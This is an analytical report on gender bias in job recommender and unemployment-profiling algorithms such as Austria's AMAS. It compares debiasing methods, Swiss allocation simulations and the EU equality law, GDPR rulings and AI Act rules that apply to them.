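For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2025), Zhang and Kuhn created 2,240 fictitious profiles on China's four largest job boards, in pairs that differed only in sex and a matching name. Between July 2020 and April 2021, the profiles received 177,320 recommendations. The two profiles in a pair received the same advertisements 87.6 per cent of the time. Among the remaining jobs, those shown only to male profiles paid 1.5 per cent more than those shown only to female profiles. Across all recommendations, the jobs shown to female profiles paid 0.2 per cent less and required 0.9 per cent less experience. Advertisements shown only to female profiles more often mentioned patience or appearance,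 while those shown only to male profiles more often mentioned leadership.

These gaps were there before the profiles had any click history, so the boards must have used the sex entered on each profile, which Chinese law permits. The Chinese pay gap is about a tenth of the French one, but it only compares profiles that listed identical careers and the same kind of desired job. The French figure also includes the effects of differences in women's and men's records and wishes.

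Recommenders can also suggest candidates to recruiters. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied such a system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The system learned from how earlier candidates responded when recruiters contacted them about a job. The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Its measure is women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

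| Candidates | Women's chance ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The 100 recommended for each vacancy | 0.64 |
| The top of that list, cut to the number recruiters contacted | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked them first | 0.85 |

The ratios compare the selected candidates with everyone whose CV was searchable, whatever their occupation. If Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, even an unbiased system would have a ratio below 1. But the mix of vacancies can't explain why the system's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85, because both figures cover the same vacancies, those where recruiters checked the list. Recruiters decided when to check the list, so the study can't show that checking it made their choices more equal.

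Jobindex has hidden candidates' names, photos and sex from recruiters since 2021. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the system learned some of its bias from the years before that.

The ratio also differs widely from the average in some occupations. Among the candidates recruiters contacted, it was 0.73 in childcare, even though most CVs in that field were from women, and 2.43 for medical secretaries. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of the hiring-software company pymetrics, argues for testing each position separately when one company's algorithm influences hiring for many positions.

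A public agency may not be able to examine the software it uses. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds and shortlists candidates through a platform called TalentClue. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 78.6 per cent of men's, just below the 80 per cent threshold used as a warning sign in a US rule of thumb. Both software and staff affect the results, but Barcelona Activa lacks key information about how TalentClue matches candidates to jobs, so it would struggle to work out how much of the gap comes from the software.

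## Ways to reduce the gap and what they achieve

Developers can correct a gender gap before, during or after a model's training. Achterhold and colleagues tried all three approaches in their audit of predictions for young job seekers in Vienna. Because the models exaggerated young women's lead in finding work, correcting them moved women out of the high group and men into it. Where women do worse than men, the same methods would do the reverse.

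### Before training

*Reweighing* leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts when the computer fits the model. The weight depends on a person's sex and outcome:

weight = (share of people of that sex × share of people with that outcome) ÷ share of people with both

The numerator is the share we would see if sex and outcome were unrelated. Women made up 40.3 per cent of the Viennese training data, and 34.0 per cent of everyone found work, so women who found work would make up 13.7 per cent of the data. They actually made up 16.2 per cent, so each of them counts for less than one person.

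| | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who found work | 13.7% | 16.2% | 0.846 |
| Women who didn't | 26.6% | 24.1% | 1.104 |
| Men who found work | 20.3% | 17.7% | 1.147 |
| Men who didn't | 39.4% | 42.0% | 0.938 |

Before weighting, about 40 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men had found work. After weighting, both rates are 34 per cent. The predictions can still differ between women and men, because the weights balance the overall rates but not the rates among women and men with the same schooling, for example.

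A more drastic method, *learning fair representations*, replaces each person's record with a mixture of a few typical profiles, five in this study. It fits the profiles so that they still help predict who finds work but reveal as little as possible about a person's sex.

### During and after training

A developer can also build the constraint into the regression. The version used in Vienna keeps this quantity close to zero:

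average of (w − share of women) × z

Here w is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and z is the sum that logistic regression converts into a probability. Keeping the quantity at zero means giving women and men the same average z. The shares of women and men above a threshold of 66 per cent can still differ, because they depend on the people with the highest scores, not on the average.

The last method, *equalised odds post-processing*, changes the decisions of a finished model. It applies a separate rule to each sex, chosen to make both kinds of error equally common among women and men while losing as little accuracy as possible. The service has to use each client's sex when it decides, which raises legal problems. But this was the only one of the four methods that Achterhold and colleagues could apply to AMAS itself, since the others require retraining.

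The table gives the results. The last two columns are head counts worked out from the published rates.

| Model | Correct forecasts | Share in the high group, women minus men | Women in the high group who didn't find work | Men in the high group who didn't find work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS reconstruction | 67% | +19 points | 10 | 0 |
| AMAS with adjusted decisions | 64% | +2 | 7 | 8 |
| New logistic regression | 69% | +30 | 14 | 3 |
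| Regression with reweighing | 66% | +10 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression with typical profiles | 64% | +9 | 12 | 14 |
| Regression with fairness constraint | 66% | +12 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Regression with adjusted decisions | 65% | +3 | 10 | 13 |

Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the methods improved fairness without compromising performance. Adjusting AMAS's decisions nearly closed the gap, but it also raised the number of people wrongly expected to find work from 10 to 15, with three fewer women and eight more men in that position. Only nine of the 24 people in the adjusted high group (38 per cent) found work, compared with 33 per cent of the whole test set, so choosing people at random would have done almost as well.

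Reweighing looks better because it more than halved the regression's gap and cut the number of people wrongly placed in the high group from 17 to 16. But the model identified fewer of the people who did find work, 15 instead of 21.

The constrained regression kept most of its accuracy but lost much of its ability to rank people. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.64 to 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Its published gaps are also inconsistent. The gap was 7 points among people who found work and zero among those who didn't. Given the success rates in this test set, those two figures imply an overall gap of about 3 points, not the published 12.

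The test set had only 204 people, so three percentage points of accuracy amount to about six people. The study is good evidence that these methods can shrink a gap in predictions, but it can't show which method is best. Achterhold and colleagues also couldn't identify which individuals or weights the corrections had changed, so an adviser would struggle to explain to a young man why he had moved into the high group.

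All of these methods also treat the outcome label as a valid measure of success. If young women's lead came from short-term jobs, a label that required longer employment might have shown men ahead, and reweighing would have shifted scores in the opposite direction. A service should therefore decide what counts as success before it corrects anything.

### Do equal predictions lead to equal employment?

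Zezulka and Genin used their Swiss records to simulate what would happen to women and men if an employment service acted on corrected forecasts. They worked in four steps:

1. They estimated how each of six kinds of programme, or no programme, would affect each person's risk of long-term unemployment.
2. They calculated three risk scores for everyone. One had no fairness constraint. Another aimed to flag equal shares of women and men. The third aimed to flag equal shares of the women and men who actually became long-term unemployed.
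3. They put people in a queue. The Flemish-style queue started with the highest risk. The Austrian-style queue started with the middle 40 per cent of risks and put everyone else behind them in random order.
4. They gave out places in order of the queue until the programmes were full. Each person got either the available programme with the best estimated effect or one drawn at random, to mark the best and worst that advisers might do.

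The first step is the hardest, because nobody can see how a person who took a computer course would have done without it. Zezulka and Genin used a method called double-robust machine learning. For each person and programme, it calculates:

estimated result = predicted result + (actual result − predicted result) ÷ probability of getting the programme

The second term applies only to people who took the programme. Suppose a woman took a course that one in five people like her take, her predicted risk with it was 30 per cent, and she found a job, which counts as 0. Her value is 0.3 + (0 − 0.3) ÷ 0.2 = −1.2. One person can't have a negative risk, but her value also represents the four similar people who didn't take the course. Averaged over many people, these terms correct the errors in the predictions. The method is called "double-robust" because the average is right if either the predicted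 results or the probabilities of taking the programme are right. Another model then averaged the values over similar people to give individual estimates.

The constraints cut the gap between the shares of women and men predicted to become long-term unemployed from 11.6 percentage points to 4.1 and 1.9, with no loss of accuracy. Their effect on actual unemployment was quite different, as the table shows for the Flemish-style queue with the best available programme.

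| Long-term unemployment | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | 41.4% |
| **Existing number of places** | | | | |
| No constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 38.6% |
| Equal shares flagged | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 38.6% |
| Equal shares flagged among those who stay unemployed | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 38.6% |
| **Five times as many places** | | | | |
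| No constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 | 34.6% |
| Equal shares flagged | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 | 34.5% |
| Equal shares flagged among those who stay unemployed | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 | 34.5% |

With the existing places, the score with the smallest gap in predictions produced the largest gap in unemployment. It left roughly 70 more women and 70 fewer men long-term unemployed than the unconstrained score did. The constraints hardly change the overall rate of long-term unemployment and mainly change who benefits. Zezulka and Genin's figures therefore don't support their claim that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall.

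### Why the gap stays open

The constraints make women's risk scores look more like men's, so they underestimate how likely women are to stay unemployed. Women then stand further back in the queue, and the two sexes get similar numbers of places on the effective courses. If a course helps women and men equally, the arithmetic is simple:

new gap = old gap − effect of the course × (share of women on it − share of men on it)

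Suppose 44 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men would become long-term unemployed, and a course with 40 places lowers a participant's risk by 11 percentage points. If 20 women and 20 men take it, both rates fall by 2.2 points and the gap stays at four points. If 30 women and 10 men take it, the gap narrows to 1.8 points.

The number of course places limits how much any priority order can narrow the gap. In the half of the Swiss sample used for the simulation, 423 people took vocational courses and 446 took computer courses, the two kinds that cut the risk most. Together they were under 3 per cent of that half. If women had received all 869 places, the average effect of these courses would have made the gap only about 0.7 points narrower than if nobody had taken one. The simulated gap therefore nearly closed only when there were five times as many places.

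The Austrian-style queue was no more efficient. With the existing places and unconstrained scores, it reached the same overall rate of 38.6 per cent and left a gap of 3.4 points instead of 3.2. The difference is tiny, but efficiency was the AMS's reason for passing over people with poor prospects. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, reach a similar conclusion from WIFO's Austrian results. They add that three groups are too coarse, because the effects of support vary considerably within each group.

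### Choosing by expected benefit

The choice of programme mattered more than the choice of queue. Giving people at the front of the Flemish-style queue a random programme instead of the best available one raised overall long-term unemployment from 38.6 to 40.0 per cent and the gap from 3.2 to 3.6 points. With five times as many places, the gap was 2.2 points when programmes were assigned at random and 0.9 when people got the best available one.

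A service can't tell from a risk score which programme to offer. Two women can have the same 60 per cent risk even if a computer course would halve it for one and do nothing for the other. In the Swiss estimates, some programmes raised the risk on average, so the wrong programme could leave someone worse off than no programme. All the programmes except job-search training were slightly more effective for women than for men, which helped to narrow the gap.

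To forecast the result of a new rule, Zezulka and Genin take each kind of woman, look at how women like her did in each programme, and multiply by the share of them whom the rule would send there. Adding this up gives the new rate for women, and the same calculation gives the rate for men. It relies on several assumptions:

- The records contain everything that affected both who got a programme and who found work. The Swiss data are unusually good here, because they include the advisers' own assessments of their clients.
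- The new rule sends nobody to a programme that people like them never took before.
- A programme works as well after the change as before it.
- The mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

The third assumption seems doubtful when a programme grows fivefold. If a bookkeeping course helps its graduates mainly by putting them ahead of other applicants, training five times as many bookkeepers will help each of them less. The comparisons that keep the existing number of places are therefore more trustworthy than the finding that the gap nearly disappears with five times as many.

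Another reason the simulation may be too optimistic is that it appears to use the same estimates to pick a person's programme and to calculate how well she does in it. An estimate that is too favourable by chance makes a programme more likely to be picked, and the error then counts as a gain. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the individual effects. They also describe their approach as rather paternalistic, because it ignores what unemployed people want.

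### When the greatest total benefit goes to the better-off

The Swiss simulation used risk to set people's priority and expected benefit only to choose their programme. A service could instead give each place to whoever would gain most from it. This would leave the gap unchanged if women and men gain equally, and widen it if men gain more. Men might gain more from a welding course simply because employers are more willing to hire male welders, and the rule would then reproduce that preference.

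Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, propose counting gains for worse-off people more heavily. Their rule chooses the allocation with the highest sum of:

μ^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε)

Here μ is a person's predicted outcome under the allocation, such as her chance of finding work, and ε sets how much weight the service gives to inequality. The rule maximises the total of μ across people when ε is zero, and the total of the logarithm of μ when ε is one.

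Suppose one place is left, and it would raise a man's chance of work from 60 to 70 per cent or a woman's from 30 to 38 per cent. Maximising the sum of their chances gives the place to the man, because he gains ten percentage points and she gains eight. Maximising the sum of the logarithms gives it to the woman, because her gain is ln(38 ÷ 30) = 0.24 and his is ln(70 ÷ 60) = 0.15. As ε rises, the place switches from the man to the woman at a value between 0.3 and 0.4.

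Körtner and Bach tested the rule on the Swiss records and found that it shifted gains towards people with worse prospects but moderately lowered the average gain. The formula doesn't include sex, so the rule helps women as a group only where their prospects are worse than men's. Among the young Viennese, it would have favoured men.

Körtner and Bach's rule leaves the predictions unchanged, so it avoids the AMS's objection that altering a forecast to make it fairer distorts the truth. That objection is fair when a method constrains the predictions. A service that used the rule would have to state openly how much extra weight it gives to a gain for a person with poor prospects, and politicians could debate that number.

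### Equal access to courses

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, used the same Swiss data to look for rules under which women and men, and Swiss and foreign clients, would get each kind of programme equally often. Their simple rules are based on age, previous earnings and whether a person has a degree.

To weaken the link between people's answers and their sex and nationality, one study replaced each answer with the person's rank within their own group. A foreign woman who earned more than 40 per cent of foreign women is then treated like a Swiss man who earned more than 40 per cent of Swiss men. The cut-offs in francs differ between the groups, so this method also applies separate thresholds by sex.

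The link in the table is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Rule | Months in work, out of 31 | Link with sex and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.07 |
| Best estimated programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.10 |
| The same, adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.03 |
| Simple rule that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.46 |
| Simple rule without them | 17.88 | 0.27 |
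| Simple rule, adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.08 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

Leaving out sex and nationality removed less than half of the link, while the adjustment removed most of it with practically no loss of employment. But the simple rules added little employment in the first place, since the best of them beat a computer course for everyone by only about one day's work in 31 months. The advisers' figure isn't comparable with the rest, because only about a quarter of people actually got a programme in 2003, whereas every simulated rule gives one to everybody. If places were scarce, weakening the link could reduce employment more.

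Individual outcomes can also change a lot while the average stays stable. Under the adjusted rule, 577 of the 11,860 people tested each worked about 1.4 months less than under the simple rule without sex and nationality, while another 595 worked about 1.3 months more. Women were overrepresented in both groups. Equal access also mostly preserves an existing gap in employment, a weakness seen in Zezulka and Genin's simulation.

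### More places and reserved budgets

A service may do better to pay for more places than to improve its model, depending on what each costs. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two mathematically. Suppose a service wants to reach the fifth of its clients with the worst prospects, has places for a fifth of all clients, and has a forecast that explains 25 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Under the paper's formula, which assumes bell-shaped distributions, the service reaches about 44 per cent of that group. A forecast that explains 45 per cent of the variation would raise this to 54 per cent, while doubling the places with the original forecast would raise it to 69 per cent.

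Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in German records. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, they added five groups of data to a forecast one by one. Information on people's past dealings with the employment agency brought most of the improvement, and the other administrative data added little by comparison. They suggest that interviews or questionnaires might add more. A service could also use these to ask about childcare and working hours. The results aren't broken down by sex, so they don't show whether the simpler forecast would treat women better or worse.

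Extra places narrow the gender gap only if enough of them go to women. A reserved budget can ensure this without changing anyone's forecast, because it directly sets the shares in the formula above. It has to apply to each kind of course, because a single target for all courses could be met while women remained underrepresented in vocational training, one of the two most effective kinds. In the Swiss sample, women were 44 per cent of the unemployed, 61 per cent of those on computer courses and 32 per cent on vocational courses.

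Reserving places for women could mean that a man with very poor prospects loses his place to a woman with better ones. Ranking people by need within each sex would reduce this problem, and funding the reserved places with new money would avoid taking places from men. Neither Zezulka and Genin nor Bearth and colleagues simulated a reserved budget, so the case for it is based on arithmetic rather than measured results.

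### Childcare as support

None of the six Swiss programmes was childcare, so a model trained on those records could never recommend it, however many clients needed it. The method also can't estimate the effect of providing childcare, because nobody in the data received it from the service.

German evidence suggests that the omission matters more for women. In *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed*, Goller, Harrer and colleagues (2021) studied short programmes for welfare recipients and found that almost all participants benefited, especially those with poor work histories. They advise taking account of the different reasons for unemployment. Women's careers had more interruptions for care, while men more often lacked openings in the fields where they worked, and a job-application course does little to address either problem.

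An employment service could offer childcare to women who have a job offer and nobody to look after their child. Kleven and colleagues found that decades of new nurseries in Austria had almost no effect on the earnings gap, but their result covers all parents, including many who didn't want a place or already had a grandmother nearby. It therefore doesn't show whether childcare would help this narrower group. A service could test that by offering places to some of these clients earlier than to others.

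### Doing without scores

A service could also stop scoring people and instead let advisers choose, use a simple rule such as months unemployed, or hold a lottery. Advisers may be no better than chance at matching people to programmes. Eppel and colleagues cite a 2007 Swiss study by Lechner and Smith in which advisers' choices led to about the same employment rates as random assignment, while statistical rules based on expected effects led to significantly higher rates.

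A good statistical rule helps only if staff follow it. In a large experiment in Swiss employment offices, also cited by Eppel and colleagues, giving advisers a statistical support system did not significantly change what they did. In Amsterdam, advisers who learned which programmes worked did not use those programmes more. A service can make a recommendation binding, but then nobody corrects it when the records miss something important, such as a nursery that has just closed.

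A lottery gives equally eligible women and men the same chance of a place, so a career break doesn't count against anyone. It also lets researchers measure a course's effect on each sex, because only chance separates the people who got in from those who didn't. Zezulka and Genin recommend partly random assignment for this reason. But a lottery, too, leaves most of an existing gap open, because it gives women and men equal shares of the places.

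## What the law allows

The Austrian courts spent five years on AMAS, but the case concerned data protection. They did not decide whether a service may give women lower scores, which is mainly a question of EU equality law. The EU's AI Act adds duties, most of which do not apply yet.

### Five years in court

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis by then |
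| 18 December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban |
| 21 December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Overturned that ruling and sent the case back |
| 1 September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again |

The judgment of the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) sets out the two main objections the authority had raised. The authority said that the statute governing the AMS described the service's tasks but did not authorise profiling, which created new information about people by combining what the AMS already knew. It also saw a breach of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AMS guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority thought that some might simply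 adopt the score.

The Federal Administrative Court rejected both objections in 2020. The court reasoned that an adviser who weighs a client's age, education and career by hand also produces an assessment, so a computer's assessment needed no separate permission. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement.

On the first objection, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof also sided with the AMS. Nobody has a legal right to a particular course or support plan, so the AMS is providing a service when it advises clients, not issuing orders as a public authority. A stricter Austrian rule for public authorities therefore didn't apply, and the statute described the tasks and the data clearly enough to satisfy the GDPR. JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung* lists sex among the data the AMS may process, but this doesn't allow the AMS to treat a woman worse because of her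 sex.

### Who makes the decision

The second objection looked much stronger by 2023. Two weeks before the Austrian judgment, the EU Court of Justice had ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. Banks decide whether to lend, but a poor score led them to refuse in nearly all cases, so the court treated the score itself as an automated decision. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the banks would have had to meet the requirements of Article 22 for the scoring.

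The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same test to AMAS. It asked whether the score largely determined which group a client ended up in and whether this affected the client significantly, even if an adviser had the formal right to decide. The lower court hadn't established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. The judges saw nothing in the AMS statute that would permit such an automated decision, so if the score was decisive, AMAS was unlawful unless the AMS could point to another legal basis.

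In 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the score from AMAS, the algorithm of the Public Employment Service (AMS), was not decisive. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the court relied on the fact that advisers interviewed clients before assessing them and were trained in what the score left out, such as motivation, debts and housing. Advisers could ask a colleague responsible for AMAS to check a doubtful score, and the system could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS also monitored how often advisers made changes. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, so the data protection authority could file only an extraordinary one.

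Most of this describes what advisers were supposed to do. AMAS never became mandatory, so the court had to judge how advisers would behave under rules that had applied only in a pilot. It found no indication that they would treat the score as decisive, which is weaker than evidence that they did not.

An experiment could have tested the point by asking advisers to assess clients before seeing the score. Suppose they disagreed with the computer's grouping of 30 out of 100 clients before seeing the score, but only five afterwards. The score would then have changed 25 assessments, even though an adviser signed off every one. If they still disagreed in 28 cases, the court's view would look well founded.

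It is also unclear how much support people lost by being placed in the low group. PPC Land reports that they kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures and lost only expensive specialist training. The WIFO researchers describe a much larger loss of training and subsidies. Both accounts could be right if the percentage counts types of support and the types lost were the most expensive.

*When Is a Decision Automated* argues that legal definitions fail to cover systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them. For example, if the AMAS score is decisive, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies. If the score only influences the decision, Article 22 gives the client no protection, although the rest of the GDPR still applies.

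### What the courts left open

The AMS won in court too late to save the project. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Johannes Kopf said the ban had forced the service to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, before the first court ruling. That wiped out nearly all of the roughly €2.5 million investment. He ruled out reviving the system because too much time had passed.

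Kopf also said the ruling certified that the AMS had acted lawfully, which is fair as far as data protection is concerned. The courts were reviewing a ban that the authority had based on data protection law. The 2023 judgment lists sex and care obligations among the model's inputs but does not address whether using them discriminated against anyone. Neither PPC Land nor Eurofound reports a finding on sex discrimination in the 2025 ruling. PPC Land's passage on "algorithmic bias" is about advisers who defer to a computer.

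### Which equality rules apply

EU law has separate directives on sex equality for different parts of life, and an employment service falls under more than one.

| What a person seeks | Directive |
|---|---|
| Job advice, training or retraining | 2006/54, on employment and occupation |
| A subsidised job | Probably 2006/54, as access to employment |
| Unemployment benefit | 79/7, on statutory social security |
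| Private insurance and most other services | 2004/113, on goods and services |

Directive 2006/54 matters most for profiling. It covers vocational guidance and training at all levels, as well as access to jobs, and it binds public bodies. It is less certain whether the directive applies to wage subsidies, but the EU court took a broad view in *Meyers* (1995). It held that a British benefit for low-paid workers with children concerned access to employment because it encouraged unemployed people to accept a job.

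### When sex itself changes the score

Direct sex discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of their sex, than another person in a comparable situation. AMAS's gender term changed people's scores because of their sex, but it did not always disadvantage women. Near the upper threshold, it could move a woman into the middle group, where the AMS planned to offer more courses, so a man with the same record would have had the stronger complaint. Near the lower threshold, a woman could lose support that a man with the same record could still get.

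The term was too small to change most people's group, so they would have found it harder to show that they had been worse off. The care feature raises the same problem, because AMAS applied it only to women.

The directive accepts few justifications for direct discrimination. An employer may require a particular sex where the job itself demands it, and states may protect pregnancy and maternity or take positive action. The directive doesn't accept accuracy as a justification, so labour minister Kocher's argument that a probability can only reflect discrimination in the labour market doesn't resolve the legal question of how the service treats the individual woman.

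The AMS's best reply would be that a woman and a man with the same record are not in a comparable situation, because employers are less likely to hire her. If a court accepted this, discrimination by employers would become a reason for the state to treat women differently too. That seems hard to reconcile with the directive's purpose, but no court has ruled on this for a job-chance score.

### When a neutral feature disadvantages women

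Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. AMAS's cut-off for days worked may well be indirect discrimination, because an average parental leave alone could put a mother in the worse category.

Unlike the gender term, this feature can be justified. Spending a limited budget well is a legitimate aim, and recent work probably helps to predict future work. The AMS would still have to show that it needed this particular rule. A lower cut-off, or one that ignored parental leave, might have predicted almost as well and harmed fewer mothers, but nobody has published that comparison.

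The decision based on the score also needs a justification. If the AMS withheld courses from the low group because it believed they helped that group too little, it would need evidence. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU court refused to accept "mere generalisations" about a rule's effect on recruitment as proof that the rule was suitable. WIFO's results would give the AMS some support for withholding commissioned training, but hardly any for withholding wage subsidies.

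Men could also bring such a claim, because AMAS put them nearly twice as often as women in the high group, which had few courses. The AMS could answer that most of these men would find work without a course.

Once a person presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU court applied this principle to a pay system that employees could not understand. Once they showed that women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. An agency that cannot explain how its software ranks people could face a similar burden of proof.

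Removing sex from a model changes its legal position more than its scores. The law almost never permits a difference in scores that comes from using sex as an input, but the service may be able to justify one that comes from other variables.

### The comparison with insurance

Insurers also use group averages to predict what will happen to individuals. The directive on goods and services barred them from charging women and men different premiums, but let member states keep such differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU court struck down this exception with effect from 21 December 2012.

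The ruling weakens the argument that a sex-based score is lawful because the statistics behind it are sound. Young women had fewer serious car accidents than young men, but insurers could no longer give a woman a cheaper policy for that reason alone.

The court's ruling on insurance premiums does not settle whether employment services may use sex in their predictions. The goods and services directive excludes employment, and the court's reasoning was fairly narrow and did not forbid every statistical use of sex. Lawmakers had set equal premiums as their goal but allowed an exception with no end date, which would have let states defeat that goal indefinitely. A premium also sets what a customer pays, whereas a job-chance score is one step towards a decision and may bring a woman more help.

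A less famous Finnish case is closer to job prediction. A man injured at work received a smaller lump sum than a woman of his age would have, because women live longer on average. In *X* (2014), the EU court held that the directive on social security prohibits this, since nobody can be sure that a particular woman will outlive a particular man. The same reasoning could apply to a woman whose own job prospects are better than the average for her sex. But this case also concerned the amount of a payment, not a forecast that an adviser could correct.

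Insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling give the example of engine size, which can affect a motor premium even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because it is a risk factor in its own right. By analogy, a service would have a better case for using days worked if that feature measured something relevant to finding a job and was not just a proxy for being a mother.

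### What positive action permits

EU law lets member states give specific advantages to the underrepresented sex, or compensate for disadvantages in people's careers. The AMS's budget target for women fits this description well. Austrian law requires the service to use its support to counteract discrimination against women in the labour market.

EU case law gives some support to reserving training places for women. In *Badeck* (2000), the EU court accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of the public service's training places for women in occupations where they were underrepresented. The rule applied only where the state had no monopoly on the training, and men could take the places if too few women applied. An employment service could defend a similar rule more easily for welding courses than for office courses that women already fill.

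The court has been stricter about automatic preferences for jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that always gave the job to the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. A correction that applies a different threshold to each sex, with no way to consider the individual, would be harder to defend than a reserved budget.

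In *Lommers* (2002), a Dutch ministry had reserved its subsidised nursery places for female staff, except in emergencies. The court accepted this because a lack of childcare might lead women to give up their jobs, but only if fathers raising children alone could apply on the same terms. An employment service could therefore probably give mothers priority for childcare, but it would have to offer the same terms to lone fathers, whom AMAS treated as having no care obligations.

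AMAS's gender term would be hard to defend as positive action because the AMS included it to make the forecast more accurate, not to compensate women.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. The list includes software used to recruit or select people, for example by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. It covers recruiters' tools and probably many job recommenders.

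The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems has no separate entry for profiling by employment services. Such profiling could fall under the entry for systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or under the one for systems that determine access to vocational training. The Act exempts some listed systems that merely prepare a human decision, but not those that profile people. An employment service therefore could not claim the exemption by arguing that its score only helps advisers, as the AMS did when it won its case under the GDPR.

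It is less clear whether AMAS would count as AI. Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude simple prediction systems, such as those that use a historical average as the forecast. AMAS came close to that because it used a table of past success rates, although it first sorted people by thirteen features. Kopf said that today one would probably use AI instead of AMAS's "regression calculations". The random forest in Flanders is much more clearly covered.

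The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements would help where records of self-employment are missing or the data include too few mothers returning to work, but they would not remove a gap that appears in accurate data. Developers must also look for and address biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's results influence its future data. The Act relies on equality law to determine which gaps are unlawful.

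Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this year's amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The GDPR does not class sex as specially protected data, so services could already compare women with men. The change matters more for checks that combine sex with health or ethnic origin.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override it. Before first using such a system, a public body must also assess which groups it could harm. An employment service would then have to consider the effects on mothers and older migrant women itself, instead of leaving outsiders to work them out after launch.

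These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mostly bought time. Until December 2027, a woman who objects to her score has to rely on equality law and the GDPR.
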